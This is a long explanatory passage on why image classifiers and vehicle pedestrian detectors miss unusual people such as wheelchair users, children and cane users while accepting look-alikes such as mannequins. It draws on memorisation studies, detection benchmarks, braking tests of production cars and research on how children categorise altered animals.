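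A network can also score well by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 31,250 images with corrected labels. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored highest at 90.0%, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 82.4%. On the 1,894 single-class images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 27% and GPT-4o 38%. If annotators often mislabel an unusual kind of object, a network trained on their labels may learn the same mistake, and a test that uses those labels will count it as correct.

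### Rare examples that networks memorise

The exemplar rule needs only a few stored wheelchair users to recognise another one. Ordinary networks do not store examples in this way, but they sometimes depend on individual training images to a similar degree. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this dependence. For each training image, they defined

memorisation = P(correct if the image is in the training set) − P(correct if it is not)

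Here P is the probability that a newly trained network labels that same image correctly. A typical picture of a bee scores near 0 because the network can label it correctly after training on the other bee pictures. An image scores near 1 if the network labels it correctly only after training on it. Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of a training image on a test image in the same way, by comparing accuracy on the test image after training with and without the training image.

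The researchers trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet's training images, and compared the networks that had trained on a given image with those that had not. Leaving out each image in turn would have required millions of training runs. They repeated the comparison with 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The high-scoring images included unusual members of their classes, but also ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, so a network that memorises the useful exceptions also memorises mistakes.

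The researchers next looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had such a large effect. The two images in a pair usually looked alike.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images that belonged to such pairs and trained the networks again:

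| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 that belonged to pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The large drop on the 888 images is partly due to how the researchers selected them. A more informative result is that these images, less than a tenth of the test set, accounted for almost the entire fall in overall accuracy. The removed examples had helped classify a few test images that resembled them and made little difference elsewhere.

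Some of the pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which makes the networks look better at handling new unusual objects than they are. Almost all pairs with an influence above 40 percentage points were of this kind. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those did not come from the same set of photographs.

A further experiment on CIFAR-100 showed that most of the memorisation occurs in the layers that produce the features. When the researchers kept the features of a fully trained network and retrained only its final layer on random samples, just 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual training images close to the rest of their class, so the final layer could classify them without treating them as exceptions.

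In the two-feature example, this would be like moving the three wheelchair users from (4, 2) towards the walking adults at (8, 8). The prototype rule would then classify them correctly, because the pedestrian class would have a single cluster. A new wheelchair user would benefit only if the network moved her too, which is more likely if she resembles one of the three.

Feldman and Zhang conclude that anything that limits memorisation, possibly including compressing large networks into smaller ones, will do the most harm to groups with few training examples. The weight given to each training image may also matter. In *Incorporating Prototype Theory in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman report that accounting for how typical the training images were greatly improved a network's results on a set of atypical images, without any training on that set.

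### Familiar objects in unusual poses

An ordinary object can produce an unusual image if it is tipped over or seen from an odd angle. Researchers can use computer models to test the same object in typical and unusual positions. Alcorn and colleagues did this with 3D models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They ran images of the models through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google.

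The network classified 83% of ordinary views correctly, but when the researchers placed and rotated the objects at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of rotation because random placement also changed each object's distance from the camera. Many objects were therefore small in the image, and most of the network's correct answers were for nearby objects.

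Another test started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one setting at a time. Randomly changing a single rotation angle, with distance held fixed, made the network fail in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the axis. For a typical object and starting pose, the smallest turn that caused an error was only 8 to 10 degrees.

Alcorn and colleagues also trained an older network, AlexNet, on pictures of the 30 objects in unusual poses. Its error rate on new random poses of the same objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The added examples helped the network recognize those particular objects but taught it little about their classes. However, each class had just one 3D model in training, so we can infer little from the experiment about what training on hundreds of different buses would have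 achieved.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) isolated rotation more cleanly and tested people on the same pictures as the classifiers. They rendered 51 objects without a background, each upright and in one or two unusual poses, and asked for a choice between two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Upright | Rotated |
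|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five image classifiers | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The last three rows are general-purpose models that accept both text and images. Their results vary widely, so failure on unusual poses was not inevitable even in 2024. The researchers could not tell whether Gemini's success came from different training data or a better way of using the two labels.

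Another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified nearly half the rotated pictures, and its wrong answers served as the alternative labels for them. This made the test harder for networks that share EfficientNet's weaknesses. The five image classifiers scored 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly. People with enough time were almost perfect on both sets, so the choice of pictures does not explain the whole gap between people and the classifiers.

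The networks labelled a picture of a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because the stretcher's legs looked like matches. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on details where people used the overall structure. This is an interpretation of individual pictures, because the experiment did not vary structure and detail separately. But it fits the idea that an unusual pose hides the features that members of a class normally share and leaves visible others that resemble a different class.

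### Unusual views and newer models

The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Tests from 2025 and 2026 include newer models, but they mostly measure skills related to recognition rather than whether a model can name an object in an unusual pose.

*RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify how far a picture had been turned. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified upside-down pictures more than 70% of the time, but every model tested had trouble with quarter turns. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models averaged 87.8% at detecting whether an object had rotated, and the strongest came close to 100%, but models systematically failed at estimating how far the object had rotated.

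The near-perfect scores on detecting rotation make it likely that the best current models handle unusual views better than Inception-v3 did. They do not give an error rate for recognising objects, because a model can detect that a bus has been rotated without identifying it as a bus, or identify the bus without detecting which way it has been turned.

Studies of the features themselves show that networks still differ. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) compared nine widely used networks, including CLIP, and found that their features became unstable at some viewpoints. Some of these views were merely uncommon, such as an odd view of a cushion. Others hid the object's structure, such as a view in which the camera's position concealed most of a painting. More training pictures of paintings could not restore the information missing from that view.

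*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well networks could pick out the parts of an object across different views. DINOv3 did best, while SigLIP 2, which learns from pictures and text, did substantially worse. Yet the original SigLIP correctly named 84.0% of the rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' two-choice test, more than any of the five image classifiers. A network may still identify a whole object when its features for individual parts change with the viewpoint, so unstable features alone do not show that it will reject an unusual member of a class.

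## Unusual pedestrians and cyclists in detection tests

The experiments on rotated and unusual objects tested classifiers rather than the detectors used in vehicles. Few tests of detectors report separate scores for unusual pedestrians and cyclists. Those that do often also change the camera, the training images or the labels, so a low score is not always due to how the people look.

### Photographs of dangerous situations

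Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, collected 951 photographs of dangerous situations on the road, which they called Precarious Pedestrians. They searched Google Images and Baidu Images for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider", added some pictures from an existing collection of human poses, and drew a box around each person by hand. The photographs show people tripping, children running in the road, and motorcyclists making dangerous manoeuvres. Others show people looking at their phones as they cross. These people may be in danger, but they look much like other pedestrians, so the collection does not test only unusual appearance.

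Half the photographs were for training and half for testing. Huang and Ramanan compared existing detectors with their own network, RPN+, which they trained in several ways. The existing detectors had all been trained on the Caltech dataset, ordinary street video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. The table gives miss rates at 0.1 false positives per image for RPN+ and for RPN/BF, the best of the existing detectors.

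| Detector | Training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| RPN/BF | Caltech | 54.5% |
| RPN+ | Caltech | 58.8% |
| RPN+ | Synthetic only | 83.5% |
| RPN+ | Real Precarious photographs only | 72.4% |
| RPN+ | Synthetic, then real Precarious | 48.5% |
| RPN+ | Synthetic, then selected synthetic mixed with real, then real | 42.5% |

The synthetic images came from a game engine. A program placed 4 to 8 figures, chosen from 20 models that included cyclists and skateboarders, against a photographic background and randomly varied their poses, angles and lighting. Most of the scenes looked little like real accidents, so Huang and Ramanan trained a second network to distinguish synthetic images from real Precarious photographs. They ran it on 8,000 new synthetic images and kept those it rated most likely to be real. The method worked best when they kept about as many synthetic images as there were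 real training photographs, roughly 500.

The fall in miss rate from 54.5% to 42.5% combines a change of detector with a change of training data. With RPN+ in both cases, the new training data reduced the miss rate from 58.8% to 42.5%. However, the final version was trained on real photographs from the same collection as the test, and the Caltech detectors were not. Training on unselected synthetic images and then on those photographs gave a miss rate of 48.5%. The selected images can therefore account for at most six percentage points of the reduction, and some of that may be due to the extra round of training.

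Detectors did much better on ordinary scenes. The best one in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* had an average miss rate of 14.2% on Caltech, or 10.0% after the researchers corrected the labels. These figures average over a range of false-positive rates, so they are not directly comparable with the table. The Caltech-trained RPN+ would have ranked sixth of 68 entries on the Caltech leaderboard, but it missed more than half the people in the Precarious photographs.

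Unusual appearance is only one possible reason for this gap. The Precarious photographs came from many cameras, while the Caltech video was filmed from a single moving car. The Precarious photographs also contained more people per image and more cyclists and motorcyclists, and the people varied more in size and in the shape of their bounding boxes.

Box shape matters because a detection counts only if its box overlaps the annotator's box sufficiently. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the minimum is usually 50%. Suppose a person who has fallen over fits a box 2 metres wide and 1 metre high, and a detector trained mostly on standing people draws a box 1 metre wide and 2 metres high around the same centre. The boxes share 1 square metre and together cover 3, so the overlap is about 33%. The test records a missed person and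 a false positive, although the detector found someone in the right place.

Raising the minimum overlap to 70% increased the final detector's miss rate from 42.5% to 73.7%, so many of its boxes must have fitted loosely. A vehicle might still brake for a person in a loosely fitting box, so miss rates on unusual poses can exaggerate how often a detector fails to notice someone.

Huang and Ramanan also tested the final detector on Caltech. They describe the results as disappointing but give no figure. They suspect that the people in the two collections differed too much in size and proportions. If so, the extra training shifted the detector towards unusual scenes at the expense of ordinary ones.

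The detectors ranked in the same order on the selected synthetic images as on the real photographs, so rendered scenes could help developers compare detectors on events that are hard to photograph. The miss rates could still differ, however, and developers need the actual rates to judge whether a detector is safe.

### Cyclists and side views in ordinary street video

The Caltech video mostly shows people from the front or back, because most of them are walking along the pavement parallel to the car. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* reports that the Checkerboards detector gave low scores to some people seen from the side and to some cyclists. The researchers suggest that the training set contained too few examples of both.

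A side view of a walking adult would not look strange to a person, but it can be unusual in a training set filmed this way. The researchers proposed adding images of cyclists and side views from outside the training set but did not test whether this would help, so their explanation is a hypothesis based on errors they had sorted by eye.

Many of the people the detector missed appeared small in the image, and small figures also tend to be blurred and poorly exposed. The researchers therefore measured size, blur and contrast separately. Blur and contrast had no apparent relation to the detector's scores, so the likely cause was the small number of pixels.

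People could still find most of these pedestrians. Experts marked everyone they saw in single frames, shown in random order so that they could not use the rest of the video. When detectors were set to find about 95% of the pedestrians, the best ones made roughly ten times as many errors as the experts. So the frames contained useful information that the detectors of 2015 did not use. Checkerboards relied on hand-designed image features, so the mix of errors may differ for current networks.

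In the same exercise, 402 false positives fell into eleven kinds. The most common were parts of the background, mainly vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights. Others were second boxes around a person the detector had already found, or real people the original annotators had overlooked.

When the researchers relabelled the dataset, they told annotators to mark posters, statues and other human shapes as areas to ignore. A detector that reports a statue as a pedestrian is therefore not penalized. This is sensible for comparing detectors on real people, but it removes look-alikes from the test.

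### Children, strollers and scooters in driving data

More recent driving datasets label people in more detail. nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with cameras and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), has separate labels for adults, children, construction workers and police officers. Its standard benchmark merges all four into "pedestrian" and leaves out strollers. Adults make up most of the merged class, so a detector can score well on "pedestrian" while detecting children poorly.

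Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, retrained existing detectors on 18 separate nuScenes classes. The detectors had to label each object correctly and locate it in 3D within a set distance of its true position. CenterPoint, a widely used LiDAR detector, had an average precision of 81.2% for adults but only 0.1% each for children and strollers.

The researchers then let all the classes share one set of features, trained the detector to predict each object's broader group as well as its exact class, and discarded LiDAR detections that had no camera detection nearby. After these changes, average precision rose to 31.6% for strollers but only to 5.3% for children.

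*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) gave the camera a larger role. Its system projects each LiDAR detection onto the camera image and looks for an overlapping camera detection. If the two labels differ, the system keeps the position from the LiDAR and the label from the camera. The table compares this system with CMT, an earlier detector that also combines the two sensors. "Personal mobility" covers small devices such as scooters and skateboards.

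| nuScenes class | Average precision, CMT | Average precision, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| Construction worker | 34.4% | 63.9% |
| Child | 4.7% | 32.1% |
| Police officer | 7.3% | 16.1% |
| Stroller | 0.9% | 45.4% |
| Personal mobility | 4.1% | 42.3% |
| Bicycle | 66.7% | 77.3% |

Part of the gain came from training on extra camera images, which raised the average for the six rarest classes from 16.9% to 23.5% at one stage of development. The problem also appears in a newer detector, CCF, published in 2026. After Ma and colleagues retrained it, CCF averaged 79.8% on the common classes and 9.2% on the rarest.

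The differences grew with distance. Within 30 metres, the new system's average precision was 90.2% for adults, 37.0% for children and 48.9% for personal mobility devices. Beyond 30 metres, it was 63.9%, 1.5% and 0%. The exact values are uncertain because the test may have had few distant examples of rare classes, but a car travelling at speed needs to recognise people at these distances.

These scores count a child or police officer labelled "adult" as a miss, even though the system has still detected a person for the vehicle to avoid. The scores for children therefore do not mean that the system overlooked two-thirds of them, as the result for police officers makes clear. Officers look much like other adults, yet their average precision was only 16.1%, the lowest of any class of people.

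Both nuScenes studies used a second version of average precision to try to separate these labelling errors from more serious ones. When scoring the "child" category, this version ignores detections labelled "child" that match an adult or another kind of person, instead of counting them as false positives. Under this rule, the newer system's score for children rose from 32.1% to 44.7%. But the rule gives no credit when the system labels a real child "adult", so the score still does not measure how many children the system failed to detect as people.

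Two other results suggest that it located most of them. CenterPoint, the LiDAR detector that supplies the positions, found 95.5% of the people in the pedestrian group on average. But adults dominate this figure too, so the detector could still have missed many children. Ma and colleagues also replaced the camera's detections with boxes and labels drawn by people, which raised the average for the rarest classes from 29.2% to 73.6%. The LiDAR detector must therefore have located many rare objects that the camera detector missed or mislabelled.

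In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images in which they had labelled people by age, sex and skin tone. On average, the detection rate was about 20 percentage points higher for adults than for children. The detectors failed to find the missed children at all, so confusion between the labels "child" and "adult" cannot explain the gap.

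Size might explain part of the difference, because a child occupies fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. To measure the effect of appearance alone, researchers would have to compare children and adults who are the same size in the image and equally visible. The total difference matters for road safety, whatever its cause.

None of the 18 nuScenes classes covers wheelchair users, and cargo bicycles have no class of their own. A detector could miss every wheelchair user or every cargo bicycle without visibly changing these scores.

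### People who use mobility aids

The Montreal dataset *PMMA* includes wheelchair users. Its developers filmed volunteers in a university car park with a camera on a 4-metre pole and labelled nine categories of people. They then took seven detectors pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs and trained them further on the footage. YOLOX did best overall, with a mean average precision of 49.5%, just ahead of Faster R-CNN at 49.4%.

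The score averages over several minimum overlaps, so loosely fitting boxes reduce it. The table gives the figures for each category.

| Category | YOLOX | Best of the seven detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Person with a cane | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4% | 52.2% |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9% | 53.9% |
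| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3% | 44.2% |
| Wheelchair user and pusher, as a group | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| The pusher in such a group | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| The wheelchair user in such a group | 70.8% | 70.8% |

Detection scores were much higher for wheelchair users than for pedestrians without an aid. Wheelchair users look unlike most people on foot, which helps a detector that has a separate wheelchair category and plenty of examples to learn from. Cane users were harder to identify because a cane is thin and easy to overlook, and without it the person looks like any other pedestrian.

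The detectors' confusion matrices, which compare the true categories with the reported ones, show that all seven often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid, and wheelchair users with walker users. The laser-based detector DROW had a similar problem with wheelchair and walker users.

Labeling a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian counts as a mistake in this test but would rarely endanger anyone. It also adds false positives to the ordinary pedestrian category. In one test video, YOLOX with a tracking program reported 30,304 pedestrians without aids across all the frames, while the annotators had marked 17,383. Across all nine categories, it reported only 10% more people than the annotators had marked, so some of the extra pedestrians were probably people the system had detected but misclassified.

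Merging the categories would eliminate many of these errors. The low score for cane users is a more serious problem for a traffic survey that counts them or a vehicle that should give them more time to cross.

The detectors also scored low on partly hidden people, though again they had not necessarily missed them. YOLOX's average precision fell from 56.0% for fully visible people to 13.4% for partly hidden ones, while its average recall, the share of real people it found, rose from 80.2% to 85.3%. Since recall rose, the lower precision must come from how the test counted or ranked the detector's other reports.

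The test may also overstate how well the detectors would work on a real street. The users were played by graduate students who didn't need mobility aids. They shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and swapped them during filming. A detector could learn the look of these particular aids and still fail on a powered chair, or on the woman in DREDF's anecdote. Alcorn and colleagues' network had a similar problem with new models of familiar objects.

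The training and test images were also all recorded in one car park on the same day. About 85% of the test frames came from a video not used in training, though the camera was in the same position as for one of the training videos. The other 15% came from a video that also supplied about 60% of the training frames.

Tracking results suggest that it matters whether a test video shares footage with the training data. The researchers scored how well each system both detected people and followed them from frame to frame, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The best overall score was 54.9% on the separate video and 79.4% on the one shared with training. For cane users, every system scored below 10% on the separate video but much better on the shared one. The two videos also differed in viewpoint and number of people, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the shared footage.

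*PMMA* gives good evidence that detectors can learn to find people in wheelchairs when the training data include many of them. It does not measure how often a detector trained mainly on people walking would miss a wheelchair user, because every detector in the test had been trained on labelled wheelchair users. The camera was also 4 metres above the ground, which gives a different view from a camera on a car. To test the weakness that DREDF describes, researchers would need to run a vehicle's detector, without retraining it, on matched images of wheelchair users and people on foot.

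### Tests of production cars

Tests of finished cars measure whether the car brakes in time. This depends on detection, but also on how the car tracks the person, predicts a collision and decides when to brake. A car that fails to brake may have detected the person but calculated that braking was unnecessary.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, published such a test in 2025. It drove three cars towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. IIHS concluded that clothing with reflective strips, which makes people easier for human drivers to see, can prevent some cars from recognising them.

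The collision rates cover all the outfits and lighting conditions, so they do not measure the effect of reflective clothing alone. Still, the finding fits the distinction between being hard to see and looking unusual. A road worker in reflective strips is easy to see at night, but may appear in a camera image as a few bright bars that look little like a person. This explanation is a guess, because the trials measured braking and not the visual features the cars' software used. The Subaru's results show that a production car could cope with these conditions.

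The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, tested the automatic emergency braking of four cars with dummy cyclists and motorcyclists (Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*). Each car approached a dummy from behind while the dummy was stationary, moving more slowly than the car, or braking to a stop. The researchers also varied the dummy's position across the lane, so that some bicycles were nearly in line with the car's centre and others were closer to its edge.

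The report lists runs in which cars struck a bicycle or motorcycle dummy while decelerating at less than 0.25 g, far less than in hard braking. The matching US safety standard uses a dummy car to test braking for a vehicle ahead, so a car could pass those tests without encountering a bicycle.

A test dummy has to look real to the car's sensors. International standards specify how strongly a bicycle or motorcycle dummy should reflect radar at different distances and angles, and Forkenbrock and colleagues checked two makes of each against these limits. Dummies built to a common standard make tests repeatable and allow fair comparisons between cars, and they work much like physical prototypes.

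Reliable braking for standard dummies shows only that a car can handle people who resemble them. The bicycle dummy is an adult on an ordinary bicycle. A test in which the car approaches it from behind does not show whether the car would recognise a rider who is crossing, has fallen off, or is using a cargo bicycle or a low hand-powered cycle. A test with an adult pedestrian dummy that walks upright across the road does not show how the car would respond to someone crawling or sitting in a wheelchair.

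Testing more kinds of dummy would fill some of these gaps. IIHS exposed a weakness just by changing the dummy's clothes. But testers can only include the variations they think of, and each one multiplies the number of runs needed at different speeds, distances and light levels.

### How averages hide a small group

Suppose that 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and that a detector misses half of them but only 2% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

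0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 50% = 2.24%

The overall miss rate is only 0.24 percentage points higher than it would be if the detector missed 2% of both groups. In a test with 10,000 pedestrians, random variation alone could move the measured rate about 0.27 points above or below a true rate of 2%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate could not tell whether the detector had a problem with wheelchair users or had been tested on a slightly harder set of people.

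Labeling wheelchair users separately would make the problem obvious. The same test would include about 50 of them, and the detector would miss about 25. If it detected them as reliably as everyone else, it would miss about one.

A small sample can reveal a very high miss rate, but it takes a much larger one to show that the rate is low. If a detector misses a proportion p of a group, the probability that it finds all of n independently chosen members is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is no more than 1%, a tester needs enough trials without a miss to bring this probability down to 5% when p is exactly 1%:

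0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

The test therefore needs about 300 wheelchair users, and the detector must find every one. If it misses one, the tester needs 473 trials to support the same claim. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, so a realistic test should be larger still.

Ordinary street recordings rarely include enough wheelchair users to measure how often a detector misses them. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a developer would have to record about 60,000 different pedestrians to find 300 wheelchair users. The Caltech video includes about 2,300 pedestrians, of whom perhaps 12 would use wheelchairs at that rate. A detector that found all 12 could still have a miss rate as high as 22% for wheelchair users.

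Counting every frame as a separate trial would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The Caltech annotations contain 350,000 boxes but only 2,300 different people. At 15 frames per second, a wheelchair user who is in view for 20 seconds appears in 300 frames. If the detector recognises her in one frame, it will probably recognise her in the next, because her chair, posture and clothing have hardly changed. The *PMMA* test set has more than 5,000 frames but only 52 separate tracks, and the same students may appear in several of them.

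The 300 trials therefore need to include different people, wheelchairs and places. The limit they establish would apply only to the conditions in which the tester recorded them. A detector that found 300 wheelchair users by day might still miss many at night, and tests with 300 people in manual wheelchairs would reveal little about how well it detects someone on a mobility scooter. The tester also has to keep the false-positive rate the same as in normal driving.

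## Why look-alikes are accepted

A pedestrian detector in a car has to recognize unusual pedestrians, such as wheelchair users, and also reject things that are not pedestrians. The hardest things to reject are look-alikes, such as mannequins, statues and life-size photographs of people. A reflection in a shop window is slightly different because it shows a real person who is standing somewhere else.

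### From appearance to membership

The argument that resemblance cannot guarantee membership has three premises:

1. Whether an object belongs to a class depends on what it is.
2. The classifier has access only to how the object looks.
3. Some objects outside the class look like typical members.

If all three are true, a classifier that accepts everything resembling a typical member will sometimes accept a non-member. We can't infer how often from this argument, because a rule that isn't guaranteed to be right could still be right about almost every object on a street.

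A bronze statue has the outline of a pedestrian, but in a clear image its colour and surface distinguish it from a person. A wax figure in real clothes matches a pedestrian's colour and surface too, and from across a road it may look exactly like someone standing still. A person in a bear costume is a pedestrian who looks like a bear. A classifier that answers "bear" both rejects an unusual pedestrian and accepts a look-alike of a bear.

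The second premise still holds if a vehicle has other sensors besides a camera, because every sensor measures only some of an object's properties. For example, the bicycle dummies from the braking tests were built to resemble a rider to both camera and radar.

### Animals altered to look like other animals

The first premise is a claim about classes, and the psychologist Frank Keil tested whether children share it. In experiments published in 1989, he told them stories about doctors who altered animals and objects. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a teaching guide to the method, gives the wording of two such stories. In one, doctors shave off some of a raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sack of "super smelly stuff" inside its body. The experimenter shows a picture of the result and asks whether the animal is a skunk or a raccoon.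 In the other, doctors saw off a coffeepot's handle and spout, cut a window in the pot and fill it with bird food.

In the guide's procedure, an experimenter tells eight stories about animals and eight about artifacts to children aged five, seven and nine, and asks them to explain their answers. Two people then score each explanation 1 if the child accepts that the thing has changed category, 2 if the child is undecided, and 3 if the child insists that it has not changed category.

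According to JoVE, children of all three ages typically accept that an altered artifact has become a new kind of thing. When a raccoon is altered, five-year-olds either accept the change or cannot decide, while older children increasingly say that it is still a raccoon. The age at which children reject a change also depends on how drastic it is. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) reports that children already deny at four or five that a porcupine can become a cactus, but don't deny that a raccoon can become a skunk until seven or eight.

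The artifact stories show that the first premise is stronger for some classes than for others. A coffeepot turned into a birdfeeder also works as a birdfeeder, so its new appearance is a good guide to what it now is. Pedestrians are more like the raccoon, because dressing a mannequin in a coat does not make it a person.

Keil's children had an advantage over a classifier because they were told that the animal had started out as a raccoon. In another of his experiments, children heard about an animal that looked and behaved like a horse but had the insides and ancestry of a cow. Children gave the answer "cow" at a later age and with less confidence than they gave the answer "raccoon". According to Gelman, young children look past appearances when an adult tells them what something is, but they usually rely on surface features such as shape when they have to categorise it themselves. A classifier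 that receives a photograph of a mannequin also has to categorise it without being told what it is.

Adults sometimes classify things by appearance. Lance Rips told people about a bird-like creature that toxic waste had made look like an insect. They rated it more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, tested this result with similar stories. In one, a creature that looked and acted like a hummingbird came to look and act like a bee, although its offspring still resembled hummingbirds. The two ratings differed when the same people gave both, but not when separate groups each gave one. When the stories left out the offspring, most people classified the creature by appearance and behaviour alone.

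Hampton and colleagues conclude that few people judge strictly by a hidden essence. They think people more often consider a network of connected properties and give extra weight to those that cause others. This weakens a strong reading of Keil's results more than it weakens the argument about look-alikes. In the hummingbird stories, the creature's behaviour had changed along with its looks, which suggests that its inner workings had changed too, whereas a mannequin shares only a person's looks. A driver also needs to know whether the figure ahead can be injured, and that does not depend on how anyone categorises it.

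### Why no distance limit works

For a classifier that accepts objects within a fixed distance of one prototype, the argument can be made exact. Let d be an object's distance from the prototype and T the limit, so that the classifier accepts the object if d ≤ T. Suppose that a look-alike is closer to the prototype than an unusual member of the class:

d(look-alike) < d(unusual member)

To accept the unusual member, T must be at least d(unusual member), which is large enough to accept the look-alike too, so no value of T classifies both correctly.

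In the two-feature example, the pedestrian prototype is at (7.88, 7.82). A mannequin that scores 8 for height and 8 for limbs is 0.2 from it, while the wheelchair user is 7.0 away. The table adds a lamp post that scores 8 for height and 0 for limbs, and gives the results at four limits.

| Object | Distance | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 | Limit 7.5 | Limit 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | 0.2 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
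| Mannequin | 0.2 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Wheelchair user | 7.0 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Lamp post | 7.8 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Person crawling | 8.4 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The classifier rejects the mannequin only at the smallest limit, where it also rejects every person. Raising the limit from 7.5 to 8.5 makes it accept the crawling person, but also the lamp post.

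Using summed similarity instead of distance does not help. With a sensitivity of 1, the mannequin's similarity to the stored pedestrians is 97 and the wheelchair user's is 3.07. The exemplar rule gives the mannequin a 0.9999 probability of being a pedestrian, compared with 0.18 for the wheelchair user. If a score ranks a non-member above a member, no threshold on that score can classify both correctly.

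The second pedestrian prototype suggested earlier avoids some of these errors. A classifier that accepted anything within 1 unit of (8, 8) or (4, 2) would accept the wheelchair user and reject the lamp post. It would still accept the mannequin, which has the same two scores as a walking adult, because any fixed rule, however complicated, gives the same answer to identical inputs.

### Missing information and unused information

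The mannequin and the walking adult have the same scores because the program reduced each image to two numbers. The mannequin's image may also show a metal stand, a seam at the wrist or a price tag. If so, a classifier with features that captured these details could tell the two apart.

At a greater distance, the mannequin may be only a few dozen pixels high, with no visible stand or seam. The image then lacks the information needed to tell the mannequin from a person, so no classifier can do it reliably. Suppose that 1,000 objects all produce this same image, of which 990 are people and 10 are mannequins. A classifier is most accurate if it always answers "pedestrian", which is wrong in 1% of cases.

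One way to distinguish these situations is to show people the same image. If they can identify the mannequin, the information must be in the image. If they can't, it may still be there in a form that people don't notice. The bird classifiers described earlier, for example, picked up traces of file compression that were almost invisible to people.

Information missing from one image may be present in the next one or in the rest of the scene. Mannion points out that a reflection can disappear between frames, and that real pedestrians and cyclists should be on the ground, which rules out many figures on billboards. A statue passes both checks because it stands on the ground and is present in every frame. Someone waiting to cross the road may also stay still for a while, so lack of movement doesn't immediately distinguish a statue from a person.

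### Forced choice among known classes

A classifier may also fail to use the information in an image because none of its labels fits the object. If it has labels only for pedestrians and street objects, it has to call a deer one or the other. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) note in *RbA* that models trained on a fixed set of classes tend to give unknown objects a known label with too much confidence.

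Suppose that a deer scores 5 for height and 6 for limbs in the two-feature example. The exemplar rule compares it with the stored pedestrians and street objects and gives these results:

| Sensitivity | Similarity to pedestrians | Similarity to street objects | Probability of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0000012 | 0.999 |

At the higher sensitivity, the deer hardly resembles a pedestrian, but its similarity to street objects has fallen even faster, so the classifier is almost certain that the deer is a pedestrian. A classifier with no "deer" class cannot give that answer, even if the antlers and four legs are clearly visible.

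At the higher sensitivity, a threshold on total similarity would reject the deer, because its similarity to pedestrians is about 1,500 times smaller than the wheelchair user's. The same threshold would not reject the mannequin. Forced choice therefore only partly explains look-alike errors, and it matters most for objects that don't closely resemble any known class.

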